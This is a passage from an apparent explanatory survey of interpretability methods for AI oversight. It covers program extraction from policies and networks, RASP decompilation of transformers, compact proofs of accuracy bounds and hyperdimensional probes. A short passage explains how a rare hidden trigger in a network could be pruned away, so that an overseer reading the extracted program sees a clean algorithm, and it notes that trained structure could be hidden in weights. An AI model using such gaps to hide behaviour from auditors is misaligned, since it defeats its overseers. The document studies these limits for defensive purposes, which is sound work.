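A tree with a fixed action at each leaf needs many leaves to approximate a smooth response such as steering, but a program can use a formula. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) describes a search for programs that drive a simulated racing car. People first write a sketch, a template that limits which programs the search may consider. The sketch for the racing car allowed if-then rules that switch between standard controllers, each of which corrects an error based on its current size, recent total and rate of change. The search then adjusts the program so that its actions more closely match those of a trained network. As in VIPER, the states that the program itself reaches are added to those used for this comparison.

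One of the resulting programs controls acceleration using two of the 29 available sensors. It aims for an engine speed of 0.44 (on a scale from 0 to 1) when the car is almost exactly on the centre line, and 0.40 otherwise. An engineer can check such a program by reading it, which is hardly possible with a tree of several thousand nodes.

The programs were slower than the network, taking 62 seconds per lap on an easy track and 159 on a harder one, compared with 54 and 110 for the network. Verma and colleagues proved, for example, that the acceleration changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next if the engine speed has barely changed. They also proved limits on the size of the actions, which they say are not very useful because the simulator already restricts the actions. They did not prove that the car stays on the track.

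Verma and colleagues also reported that their programs finished four unfamiliar tracks on which the network crashed. In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) suspected that the programs succeeded because they drove more slowly, so they halved the reward for speed and trained new networks. Of those that learned their training track, between 69% and 100% also finished each unfamiliar one. Only 17 of the 45 networks learned their training track, so this way of training was unreliable, but the results show that networks can generalise too. The main reason to replace a network with a program is therefore that the program is easier to read and verify.

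### Policies written by language models

Language models can now write control programs directly, without a network to imitate or a restrictive template. In *Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote a Python program, ran it and used the result to revise it. In Pong, the first versions moved the paddle towards the ball's current position, so the paddle arrived late. The model changed the program to aim for where the ball would be five steps later, and the score rose from −8 to 18 in the next game. The programs beat a standard reinforcement learning network on three of six Atari games, although the network had trained for 20 million steps.

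For simulated robots, the language model writes a list of meaningful quantities, such as body posture, and a search finds the numbers that turn them into forces. The half-cheetah program scored 3,959, close to the score of VIPER's 9,757-node tree, though the two experiments may have used different versions of the simulator. The most complex robot, a humanoid, earned its score by staying upright and typically ended about 0.4 metres behind its starting point. These are the largest tasks in this line of work, and Ahmed and colleagues report scores for them but no proofs.

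*AutoHarness* (2026) compared programs with GPT-5.2, on a high reasoning setting, in 16 single-player text games. The programs did better on three games, worse on five and equally well on eight, and they cost almost nothing to run. *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026) describes programs that play from live screenshots and that a language model revises between runs. These programs don't rely on hand-chosen inputs, but a proof about their play would have to cover how they interpret images.

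If the finished program runs without the language model, a proof about the program does not depend on trusting the model. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a simulation of steel rolling, where a controller decides how much to flatten a hot slab in each pass. A language model wrote 174 controllers, and the solver Z3 proved that each one never requests a negative reduction, exceeds the limit for a single pass or makes the slab thinner than its target. Checking a controller usually took about 0.05 seconds.

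The best controller still got stuck on 5 of 42 unfamiliar jobs. In one, the slab was 5.400015 mm thick, the target was 2 mm and the limit for a pass was 3.4 mm. The remaining 3.400015 mm was just over the limit, so the controller skipped its finishing step and requested a reduction of 0.5 mm. The simulated mill ignores reductions below 1 mm, so nothing changed, and the controller repeated the request until time ran out. It broke none of the three rules, because none of them required progress. The rules also covered only what the controller requests, and in 81 other test jobs the controller exceeded the mill's force or torque limits 13 times.

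Siboni and colleagues also found errors in their own checking tool. When the tool could not translate code for Z3, it kept using old values. It had "proved" for 63 controllers that a thicker slab never gets a smaller reduction, but only because it had analysed a reduction that never changed. The corrected tool could not prove this rule for any of the 174 controllers, and random tests found 13 that violated it.

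## Recovering programs from small trained transformers

The trees and programs described above replace a network, so nobody needs to know how the network did its job. When the network stays in use, an overseer may want to recover the program it already runs. Researchers can do this for some small networks that perform a single, precisely defined task. They started with recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and update a hidden state after each one.

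### Automata and programs from recurrent networks

A finite automaton also reads one symbol at a time, but it has a limited number of states and a fixed table that gives the next state for each state and symbol. With two states, it can track whether a string contains an even number of 1s by switching state at every 1. Automata are useful for oversight because a computer can check all their states and prove, for instance, that an automaton never accepts an email address without an @ sign.

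*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) uses L*, an older algorithm for learning automata that relies on two kinds of query. The first is whether the network accepts a particular string, which running the network answers. The second is whether a proposed automaton matches the network on every string, which is probably intractable to answer exactly. Weiss and colleagues approximated the answer by dividing the network's hidden states into regions and building a second automaton from the regions. When the two automata classify a string differently, running the network on that string shows which is wrong. The algorithm corrects the error and continues until the automata agree. They may still share a mistake, so their agreement does not prove that either matches the network.

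The method recovered the correct automaton for seven standard test languages in under two seconds each. For random languages that require ten states, the extracted automata agreed with their networks on at least 99.8% of test strings on average, even when the strings were 1,000 symbols long.

It also found errors that ordinary testing had missed. One network had learned to recognise simple email addresses and made no mistakes on 40,000 training examples or 2,000 test examples. Within seconds, the search found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Weiss and colleagues never obtained a useful automaton for this network. The last complete one had 134 states, and its accuracy on the training examples was close to chance. The search still succeeded as an audit, because each counterexample is a real input that anyone can run through the network.

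In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) turned recurrent networks into Python programs with a method called MIPS. They looked for the smallest network that could learn a task, then adjusted its weights to simplify the numbers without changing the output. This adjustment can make the extracted program much easier to read. For a network that adds up the last five numbers it has read, the program stored five numbers and added them, whereas the version extracted without the adjustment had unexplained constants such as 198 and 483.

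MIPS then groups the hidden states into clusters. In a network that adds binary numbers, it found four clusters, which represent two bits: the digit to write down and the digit to carry. The network's behaviour becomes a table of transitions between clusters, and MIPS searches for the shortest formula that fits the table. The resulting program uses the schoolbook method of addition. It takes the two input digits and the carry, writes a 1 if an odd number of the three are 1, and carries a 1 if at least two are.

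MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo could not solve from examples. GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 in total. Michaud and colleagues had kept only tasks that their networks performed perfectly, so on the other 30 tasks the network had learned the task but MIPS failed to extract a program. Sometimes noise blurred the clusters. In other cases, such as finding the most common number so far, the network stored information in quantities that vary continuously and form no clusters.

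Michaud and colleagues used the verification language Dafny to prove that the addition program is correct for binary numbers of any length. The proof applies to the program, not the network, which they tested on random pairs of ten-digit numbers. There are only about a million such pairs, so testing them all would show whether the network always adds correctly at that length, but not whether it does for longer numbers.

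### RASP, a programming language for transformers

Transformers have no single state that passes from one symbol to the next. In 2021, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced RASP, a programming language whose instructions correspond to the parts of a transformer.

Researchers first used RASP to turn programs into transformers. The Tracr compiler converts a RASP program into transformer weights, and Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, built compilers for their own symbolic language. The purpose of every connection in such a transformer is known because people designed it. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, then trained a network to reverse the Tracr compiler. The network produced a program with the right behaviour in 73% of tests, but was about 1,000 times larger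 than the transformers it decompiled. Thurnherr and Riesen also warn that compiled weights are mostly zeros, unlike the dense weights from ordinary training.

Another approach is to train transformers that are readable from the start. Friedman and colleagues (2023) and Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with designs that use discrete values instead of continuous ones. As with concept bottlenecks, the developer must choose such a design before training.

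Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, worked with transformers that had the same design as GPT-2 and ordinary training. They translated them into a dialect called D-RASP (decompiled RASP). A D-RASP program starts with two variables at each position, the token there and the position's number, and creates new variables with three main operations:

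- Select gives a score to each pair made up of the current position and an earlier one (or itself).
- Aggregate turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of some variable over the positions.
- An element-wise operation computes a new variable at each position from the variables already there.

The `select` and `aggregate` instructions together describe an attention head, and element-wise operations describe the layers between the heads. A final instruction, `project`, converts variables into scores for the next token.

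One program that Huang and colleagues recovered copies a list of distinct numbers. Suppose the input is 14, 23, 6, then a separator, and the network has so far written 14 and 23. The first select and aggregate operations store at each position the token just before it, so the position holding 6 stores 23. The second pair finds the position whose stored token matches the current token, 23, and retrieves the 6 there. Project then makes 6 the next output. Researchers had already found this mechanism, called an induction head, in real language models.

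### Rewriting the whole network

Huang and colleagues first rewrite the entire network as a D-RASP program, which they can do because the hidden state at each position begins as the sum of a token part and a position part. An attention head scores a pair of positions by multiplying a quantity from one hidden state by a quantity from the other. Each quantity has two parts, so the product expands into four terms: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each term becomes one select line. The head's output is a weighted average of hidden states, which separates into an average of the tokens and an average of the positions. These two averages become new variables, and the next layer repeats the procedure with a longer sum that includes them.

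Layer normalisation makes it hard to separate the contributions of the hidden state's parts, because it divides the state by the standard deviation of its entries, which depends on all the parts together. Huang and colleagues assume that dividing by a fixed constant would have almost the same effect. They prove that if the effect is exactly the same, the program gives the same output as the transformer on every input. In practice the match is only approximate, so the exact result applies to a slightly altered network. They cite evidence that developers can fine-tune language models to work without the variable division with little loss in performance, though an overseer would then be examining the fine-tuned model rather than the original.

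The exact program is far too long to read. In a network with four heads per layer, each head produces an averaged copy of every variable, which multiplies the number of variables by five. Huang and colleagues also split the element-wise operations so that each takes a single input, which doubles the total. Two variables become 20 after the first layer, 200 after the second and 2,000 after the third. In the fourth layer, each head compares every variable with every other, which takes 4 million select lines per head. The 16 million select lines for all four heads make up nearly all of the 16,201,616 lines in the program for one such network. By the same formula, the smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers of 12 heads, would need about 6 × 10³² lines.

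### Pruning by intervention

Most of these lines have little effect on the output. To find the ones that matter, Huang and colleagues put an adjustable gate on every connection. Closing a gate replaces the signal with a constant, which carries no information about the input. Training rewards closed gates but penalises any resulting change in the network's predictions. To avoid writing out the full program, the researchers first prune connections between whole components, then individual paths, and finally the separate comparisons within each head.

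The 16-million-line program came from a four-layer network that finds the most frequent letter in a string. Pruning reduced it to three lines. The first averages the tokens to get each letter's share of the string, the second uses the shares as scores, and the third picks the highest. The program from a one-layer network trained on the same task started with 56 lines and ended with the same three.

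These lines are better evidence of faithfulness than VIPER's trees, because they come from the network's own weights and cutting everything else barely changes the output. The evidence has two limits. Pruning finds lines that are sufficient for the task, so if a network computes the same result in two places, pruning may keep only one of them. Huang and colleagues also retrain some of the remaining parts to make them simpler.

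The last step replaces learned parts with standard operations from a small library, such as "select the previous position". This worked for 34% of select operations, 30% of projections and 19% of element-wise operations. People have to interpret the rest from heat maps and sample inputs, so a program's line count can be misleading. The program for sorting numbers has five lines, but one contains a learned table with more than 22,000 entries.

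### A program for nested brackets

Huang and colleagues also trained a network on strings of brackets nested at most four deep. At each point, the network has to say which symbols may come next: an opening bracket, a closing bracket or the end of the string. The recovered program has four lines:

1. Average all the tokens so far with equal weight, which gives the share of opening brackets, closing brackets and start markers.
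2. Apply an element-wise operation to these shares.
3. Use the results as scores for the possible next symbols.
4. Allow every symbol with a positive score.

The program needs the number of brackets still open, but it has only shares, not counts. It can calculate the number because every string begins with exactly one start marker. After "(()", there are four tokens including the marker, so the shares are 2/4 for opening brackets, 1/4 for closing brackets and 1/4 for the marker. The bracket shares differ by 1/4, which equals the marker's share, so one bracket is open.

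| Input so far | Opening share | Closing share | Marker share | Open brackets | Allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (() | 2/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 | opening or closing |
| (()) | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 0 | opening or end |
| (((( | 4/5 | 0 | 1/5 | 4 | closing |

The sample outputs that Huang and colleagues show fit this rule. An opening bracket is allowed if the difference in shares is less than four times the marker's share, a closing bracket if the difference is above zero, and the end if the difference is exactly zero. But the second line of the program is still a small neural network, because nothing in the library matched it. The researchers inferred the rule from that network's behaviour on samples and did not prove that it holds for every input.

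The test strings were all correctly nested, and the program agreed with the original network on 99% of them. On a string such as ")(", the rule would allow the string to end because the shares of opening and closing brackets are equal, even though the first bracket closes nothing. The tests do not show whether the network would do the same.

Networks trained on other depths gave less tidy results. The programs for depths 2 and 12 had 9 and 14 lines respectively, partly because the networks gave opening and closing brackets unequal weight. The depth-3 network made no errors in testing, but the method failed on it because it relied on its layer normalisation.

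### Which networks could be decompiled

The networks had at most four layers and 256 numbers in each hidden state. Huang and colleagues trained them on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They expected the networks that still worked on longer inputs to have short programs, because a rule such as "count the brackets" works at any length. They counted a decompilation as successful if the pruned program matched all of the network's predictions on at least 90% of randomly sampled inputs.

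| Type of task | Decompiled, if the network handled longer inputs | Decompiled, if it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying | 8 of 8 | 0 of 3 |
| Formal languages, such as nested brackets | 9 of 14 | 0 of 3 |

Three of the nine successes with formal languages are close to trivial. One program always gives the same answer, and two use only the current token.

For each task, this comparison uses the networks that handled long inputs best. Huang and colleagues also trained ten networks from different random starting points for each of the eight algorithmic tasks, and they decompiled 56 of the 80. They decompiled all ten sorting networks, but only one of the ten trained to count from one number up to another. They could not decompile some networks that handled long inputs, but did decompile a few that failed on them.

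Programs from different networks were often similar. The ten networks trained to find the most frequent letter had seven different sets of connections after pruning, but all ten gave the same program. This suggests that the method recovers an algorithm and not just an accident of one training run. Further training can change the algorithm with little effect on accuracy. One network that copied lists used a simpler program at an intermediate point in training than at the end, with almost the same accuracy. An audit of one version may therefore not apply to a later one.

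Huang and colleagues argue that a failure to decompile can reflect the network itself, since some networks may rely on rules of thumb that no short program describes. This is plausible, but it seriously limits the method's use for oversight, because networks that break down on unfamiliar inputs are often the ones that most need explaining. They examined six networks that were nearly perfect on short inputs and poor on long ones. When they required programs to match the networks only on short inputs, they could decompile three, but those programs did not match the networks on long inputs and so could not explain the errors there. Failure to decompile is not a dependable warning sign either, since five networks that handled long formal-language strings well also could not be decompiled.

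### What 90% agreement allows an overseer to conclude

Huang and colleagues say that they chose the 90% threshold by common sense. The threshold is reasonable for identifying a network's algorithm, but it supports only a weak guarantee. Even if someone proved that a program with 90% agreement always meets a specification, the transfer bound from the opening section would allow the network to violate it on up to 10% of similar inputs. After the library replacements, two programs fell below the threshold, to 80% and 86%, although programs from other networks trained on the same tasks stayed above it.

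Testing the network directly can give a tighter figure. The sorting network sorted at least 97.8% of lists correctly in every length range, while the final program sorted only 90% correctly. Most of the disagreements must therefore be the program's mistakes, and an overseer who used the program to predict the network's errors would be misled. The program is useful mainly as an explanation that people can test, for example by building inputs on which it should fail and checking whether the network fails too.

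A high average can also hide rare behaviour. Suppose a network sorts correctly except when 77 comes immediately before 13. In random lists of up to 150 different numbers, this happens less than 1% of the time. Removing the connections responsible would lower agreement by less than one percentage point, and pruning rewards every removal, so the exception would probably disappear from the program. An overseer looking for a hidden trigger would then read a clean sorting algorithm. The exact program would still contain the trigger, but among far too many lines to read. Higher agreement on random inputs helps only a little, because a trigger can be as rare as its designer likes. (Proofs about the network itself, the subject of the next section, avoid this problem.)

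### Extraction from larger models

Huang and colleagues doubt that any short program describes a whole language model, because its training text covers so much grammar and factual knowledge. They think language models may contain short sub-programs, such as induction heads, for particular tasks. Their method assumes GPT-2's way of encoding positions, so it would need changes to find these sub-programs in most modern models, which encode positions differently. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* attempts the smaller goal of describing part of a model by substituting a program for one mechanism in GPT-2.

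Researchers can also study a small model in place of a large one, but this makes sense only if both use the same algorithm. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to check this without extracting the algorithm. The method makes variants of each model by altering parts that do not affect the task, then tests whether the hidden states of one model's variants resemble those of the other model as closely as they resemble those of the model they were made from. The resulting score runs from 0 to 1.

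The first test of the method used transformers compiled from six known RASP programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four by sorting and two by counting. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting programs but only 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. A second test compared GPT-2 models with Pythia language models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but 0.13 between them, which fits earlier findings that the families solve the task differently. A Pythia model with 160 million parameters might therefore substitute for the 2.8-billion-parameter model in studies of this task.

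This shortcut still depends on earlier work on the large model, because Sun and Toneva used published analyses to decide which parts they could safely alter. A high score also doesn't limit how often the two models give different answers, so a proof about the small model would not carry over to the large one.

d'Avila Garcez is more pessimistic about finished models, and calls extraction from large language models "a daunting task, if not impossible" because of their size. He considers models that combine text and images more promising, since each can help to explain the other. His main proposal is to apply the cycle of extraction, revision and retraining described earlier to small parts of a network while it is still training. Only a developer could do this, and high fidelity for each part would not guarantee high fidelity for the whole, because small errors in many parts can add up.

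## Proving an accuracy bound from an explanation of the network

A program recovered from a network can match it on almost every test and still miss a rare exception that the network contains. But researchers can also use an explanation of a network to plan a proof about its actual weights. If the explanation is wrong, the proof gives a result that is weak but still true.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to output the largest of several numbers, each between 0 and 63, and tried to prove a lower bound on each network's accuracy over all possible inputs. (Mechanistic interpretability means working out from the weights how a network computes its answers.) For the main experiment, they trained 151 networks from different random starting points. Each network read four numbers and had a single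 attention head and about 8,300 parameters. Their average accuracy was 99.92%.

### Running every input

The simplest proof is to run the network on every input and count the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network. If the input is a list of four numbers, each with 64 possible values, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, different lists. Checking them all takes about 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations, which is feasible. But each extra number multiplies the number of lists by 64, so for 20 numbers the proof would take about 10²¹ times as much computation as training GPT-3.

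### Checking many inputs at once

The attention head scores each number in the list, and each number then pushes the 64 possible answers up or down in proportion to the resulting weight. Gross and colleagues found that the score depends almost entirely on the number's size. Increasing a number by one adds about 1.2 to its score, which more than triples its weight. They also found that each number mainly pushes up the answer equal to itself. The network therefore attends to the largest number and copies it to the output. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about 0.01% of lists.

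Because the head takes a weighted average, a proof can skip most lists. For the list 50, 20, 30, 10, ignoring order, any wrong answer's lead over the right one must lie between its leads for 50, 20, 20, 10 and for 50, 30, 30, 10. If the wrong answer loses on both of these simpler lists, it also loses on the original. The proof therefore only has to check lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. It assumes the worst case for the order of the numbers. This leaves fewer than 300,000 cases and cuts the computation by a factor of about four million. The proved accuracy is 95.3% on average.

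### One step with simple numbers

Even shorter proofs check a whole group of lists in one calculation. One such group contains all the lists in which 50 appears once and the other three numbers are at most 46. The last figure below is invented, and the others are rounded from typical values in one of the networks.

- The score of 50 is at least 4 × 1.2 = 4.8 higher than any other, so each of the other numbers gets at most e^(−4.8), or 0.8%, of its weight. Together they get at most 2.4% of the total.
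- The number 50 puts the right answer at least 7 points ahead of every wrong one.
- The proof does not examine the other numbers individually. It assumes that they all favour the same wrong answer by 43 points, the worst case.
- The last number also affects the output directly, without passing through the attention head. This adds at most 3 points to a wrong answer's lead.

The lead of any wrong answer is then at most

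0.976 × (−7) + 0.024 × 43 + 3 ≈ −2.8.

It is negative, so the network answers 50 for every list in the group. One calculation has covered 415,292 lists.

If the group also included lists containing 47, 48 or 49, the same calculation would give about +20. The proof would then have to count every list in the group as an error, although the network gets nearly all of them right.

### Shorter proofs give weaker bounds

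Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies, 100 of them variants of this grouping method. These five show the pattern:

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Group lists by the lead of the largest number | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the attention scores to their main pattern | 4 million | 67.5% |
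| Also avoid multiplying out the attention matrices | 2 million | 31.6% |

The last three take about the same amount of compute here because the matrices are tiny. The amounts would differ in larger models, where the bottom one's compute grows most slowly.

The proofs also worked on 604 other networks, which take lists of 5, 10 or 20 numbers as input. For lists of 20 numbers, the three-number proof took less than two minutes and gave an average accuracy bound of 88.4%.

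The tightness of the bound depends on the quality of the explanation as well as the length of the proof. Among proofs that simplify the attention scores to one pattern, the bounds were tighter for networks that followed the pattern more closely.

### Why small errors add up

The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. To shorten the proof, Gross and colleagues kept the main patterns in each matrix and treated the rest as error. In one network, this error could change the difference between two numbers' scores by at most 1.85, before the network divides all scores by about 5.7. This is small, but finding its size requires multiplying the matrices out, which the shorter proof is supposed to avoid.

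The alternative is to bound the error in each matrix separately and multiply the bounds, which assumes that the errors reinforce one another as much as possible at every step. The errors actually look like random noise and largely cancel, but nobody has found a short proof of this. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short proof exists.

The error limits in this table are theirs, and the last two columns continue the example above.

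| How the proof limits the error | Limit | Lead the largest number needs | Lists with such a lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the matrices and inspect every entry | 1.85 | 4 | 80% |
| Multiply the matrices and find the most they can stretch any input | 10.7 | 5 | 75% |
| Find the most each matrix can stretch an input, then multiply | 43 | 10 | 53% |
| Add up the squared entries of each matrix, take the root, then multiply | 2,732 | impossible | 0% |

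The network is the same in every row. Only the method of limiting the error changes, and the cheapest method proves nothing.

### What the bound is worth to an overseer

The guarantee covers the network itself, so nobody has to measure how well a replacement program matches it. The guarantee assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round, and Gross and colleagues left rounding error for later work.

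A bound of 95.3% still leaves about 790,000 lists on which the network might be wrong, and a hidden trigger could be among them. But the proof shows which groups of lists are certified, so an overseer knows which lists still need checking. The overseer can also recalculate the bound for users who send a different mix of lists, which isn't possible with just a test score from one mix.

If the overseer only wants the average accuracy, testing is better because a few thousand random lists would show with high confidence that it exceeds 99%. For now, these proofs are more useful for judging explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends them for this because they measure accuracy and simplicity together.

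The best example is *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024). Each network it studies takes two rearrangements of five objects, out of 120 possible, and outputs the result of combining them. Earlier work had given two conflicting explanations of such networks. Wu and colleagues turned one of these into a proof, but it guaranteed only 0% accuracy for every network. They then found a symmetry that both explanations had missed. If an idealised network has this symmetry, checking one input pair shows whether it is correct on all 14,400. The new proof uses this fact, then limits how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.

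With the new explanation, the bound was at least 95% for 45 of 100 networks, and the proof ran about three times as fast as checking every input. The bound was still 0% for about half of the networks, many of which lacked the full symmetry. As Wu and colleagues warn, a poor bound does not refute an explanation, because the proof may just be wasteful. But a good bound is strong evidence for an explanation, and may be stronger evidence than an intervention. When Wu and colleagues repeated an earlier team's interventions on a network that could not fit that team's explanation, the results still supported the explanation.

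### Nonlinear layers and larger models

The networks that find the largest number contain only attention, whereas most transformers also have layers of neurons that apply a nonlinear function such as ReLU. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied such a layer, with 512 ReLU neurons, in a transformer of roughly 200,000 parameters that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 59. They found that the neurons approximate the area under a curve by adding up rectangles, roughly one per neuron. From this they proved, without running the network on every input, that the approximation is off by at most 48% to 70%, depending on which of four curves is involved. The true errors were 3% to 5%. The bound is informative, but it is more than ten times the true error, and it applies to the layer's error, not the accuracy of the network's answers.

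People had to write these proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate them with a crosscoder, a feature network that describes every layer of a model using one shared list of features. To limit the total error, the proof takes the limit from the previous layer, multiplies it by the most that the current layer can amplify an error, and adds the new error from that layer's description. If every layer can triple an error and adds 0.1, the limit grows from 0.1 to 0.4, 1.3 and 4.0 over four layers.

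The paper applies this to a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. The bound is informative for a single layer of neurons, but not for the whole model. Much of the error arises when several features affect the same neuron, because the proof includes only the strongest one, which accounts for 30% of the total effect on average. Training the crosscoder differently raised that share to 60%, and it still described the model almost as accurately, so there is room to improve the bound.

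The story model is the largest model for which this approach has given a non-trivial bound, and that bound covers only one layer. Bounds on the accuracy of a complete network exist only for single-layer networks, such as those of Gross and of Wu. Proofs about GPT-2-sized models are narrower. Zhang and colleagues certify behaviour close to one input, and *Towards Verifiable Transformers* verifies a rebuilt circuit on a fixed list of prompts. To go further, researchers need more complete explanations of large models and a way to show, with little computation, that errors cancel between layers.

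### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded the work by Gross and colleagues, now hopes to avoid worst-case assumptions altogether. If 100 errors of size 1 have unrelated signs, their total could be 100 but will typically be about 10. A proof has to allow for a total of 100 unless it rules that total out, whereas ARC would accept an estimate near 10 unless someone finds a reason for the errors to have the same sign.

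In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of simple networks with random weights without running any inputs through them. Their method starts with the average and spread of the inputs, then uses the weights to calculate how the averages, spreads and correlations of the neurons' values change from layer to layer. It adds more detailed statistics when more precision is needed. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it was more accurate than sampling with the same amount of computation, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was larger for rare events, which tests can easily miss.

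These results hold on average over random weights, so they don't guarantee the estimate for any particular network. Training also creates structure that random weights lack, and the method would need information about that structure. ARC plans to record it as it forms, because it could in principle be hidden in the finished weights, so an outside overseer would need the developer's cooperation. The plan also requires a description of the inputs that real users send, which researchers can only learn from samples. The work on trained structure is at an early stage. In its 2026 account of the programme, ARC wrote that "we don't have a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully ...".

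## Reading language model states with hyperdimensional computing

The accuracy proofs above start from an explanation of how a network computes its answers, and nobody has one for a whole large language model. A less demanding approach translates a model's hidden state into a code built from known symbols and then looks up which symbols the code contains. Hyperdimensional computing, also called vector symbolic architectures, provides such codes. It represents each symbol by a hypervector, a list of thousands of random numbers, and combines symbols with simple arithmetic.

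### Symbols as random lists

A hypervector might have 4,096 entries, each set to +1 or −1 at random. The similarity of two hypervectors is the number of entries that agree minus the number that differ, divided by 4,096. Identical hypervectors have a similarity of 1. Two random ones agree on about half their entries, so their similarity is close to 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√4,096, or about 0.016. Thousands of random hypervectors can therefore serve as separate symbols, with almost no similarity between any two.

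Binding links a key to a value, such as "Mexico" to "peso", by multiplying their hypervectors entry by entry. The product resembles neither, but multiplying it by "Mexico" again, a step called unbinding, gives back "peso" exactly because each entry in the hypervector for "Mexico" squares to 1.

Bundling stores several items in one hypervector by adding them and keeping only the sign of each sum. When a +1 meets a −1 the sum is zero, so the system needs a rule for ties. Here ties become −1. With eight entries instead of 4,096, the code for "Denmark with krone, Mexico with peso" might look like this:

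| Entry | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark × krone | + | + | − | − | + | + | − | − |
| Mexico × peso | + | + | − | − | − | − | + | + |
| Sum | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Code | + | + | − | − | − | − | − | − |
| Mexico | + | − | + | − | + | − | + | − |
| Code × Mexico | + | − | − | + | − | + | − | + |
| peso | + | − | − | + | − | + | + | − |

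The last two rows agree on six entries and differ on two, which gives a score of 0.5. With 4,096 entries, "peso" also scores about 0.5, while unrelated symbols stay close to 0. A threshold of 0.1 is more than six standard deviations above chance. In a codebook (the list of all known symbols) with about 3,000 entries, the probability that any wrong symbol scores above the threshold is roughly one in four million.

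Each additional pair lowers the scores of the others. The right symbol scores 0.5 with three pairs, about 0.25 with ten, and less than 0.1 beyond about 60. Longer hypervectors don't raise this score, but they reduce the noise around it, which makes a lower threshold safe. According to *Representing Objects, Relations, and Sequences* (2015), telling 20 bundled symbols from 1,000 others takes a hypervector with between 350 and 900 entries, and telling 100 from 100,000 takes one with between 2,500 and 7,000. *Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang, 2023) proves bounds of this kind for four designs, including the one described here. These figures apply to codes that people construct, and they don't limit the errors of a network that only imitates such codes.

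### The Hyperdimensional Probe

In *Hyperdimensional Probe*, Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2025) trained a network to translate the hidden states of language models into these codes. They used 114,099 analogies, such as "Denmark : krone = Mexico : peso", covering currencies, capitals, plurals, family relations and simple arithmetic. Each of the 2,996 different words became a symbol in the codebook.

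The language model receives the analogy without its last word. The method takes the hidden states at the final token from the second half of the model's layers, sorts them into five groups of similar layers, averages each group and adds up the five averages. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2, this turns 33 lists of 5,120 numbers into one. This reduces the computation needed for the next step but hides which layer a piece of information came from.

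A second network, the encoder, then turns this list into 4,096 numbers between −1 and 1. It has 55 to 71 million parameters and is trained to output the code for both pairs, including the missing "peso".

To read the result, the researchers multiplied it by a symbol such as "Mexico" and looked for codebook entries that scored above 0.1. For the symbol, they tried the prompt's words and combinations of them, and kept whichever gave the best match to the prompt's words or the right answer. An auditor who doesn't know the answer couldn't choose the symbol this way, but knowing it probably gave the researchers only a modest advantage, since the best symbol was the obvious choice (here "Mexico") about 80% of the time.

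Bronzini and colleagues tested six models, from GPT-2 medium with 355 million parameters to Llama 4 Scout with 109 billion. They retrieved the missing word in 83% of cases on average, ranging from 69% for GPT-2 to 89% for Llama 3.1 8B. The models gave that word as their most likely next token only 35% of the time. Applying each model's output layer to the same hidden states retrieved it in 54% of cases.

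The gap was widest for Llama 4 Scout, which ranked the right word first in 8% of cases, while the probe found it in 87%. Some of the gap is a formatting problem, because the model's top prediction was a blank space 76% of the time, and the right word was among its top five in half of all cases. An overseer therefore can't treat the whole gap as knowledge that the model has but doesn't express.

### What the training scores mean

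On analogies held out from training, the encoder's output had a similarity of 0.86 to 0.89 to the correct code, depending on the language model. These scores should be compared with a baseline of 0.5, because a control in which Bronzini and colleagues shuffled the encoder's inputs still scored 0.50. They treat this baseline as empirical, but it follows from the rule for ties.

If ties become −1, an entry of the code is +1 only when both products are +1. This happens a quarter of the time, so three quarters of the entries are −1. An encoder that learns nothing from its input does best by outputting −1 everywhere. It then matches 75% of the entries and differs on 25%, for a similarity of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. For the shuffled inputs, the paper reports the same accuracy (0.750) and similarity (0.500), with an average output of −0.88. If ties had been broken at random, the same encoder would have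 scored about 50% accuracy and a similarity of about 0.

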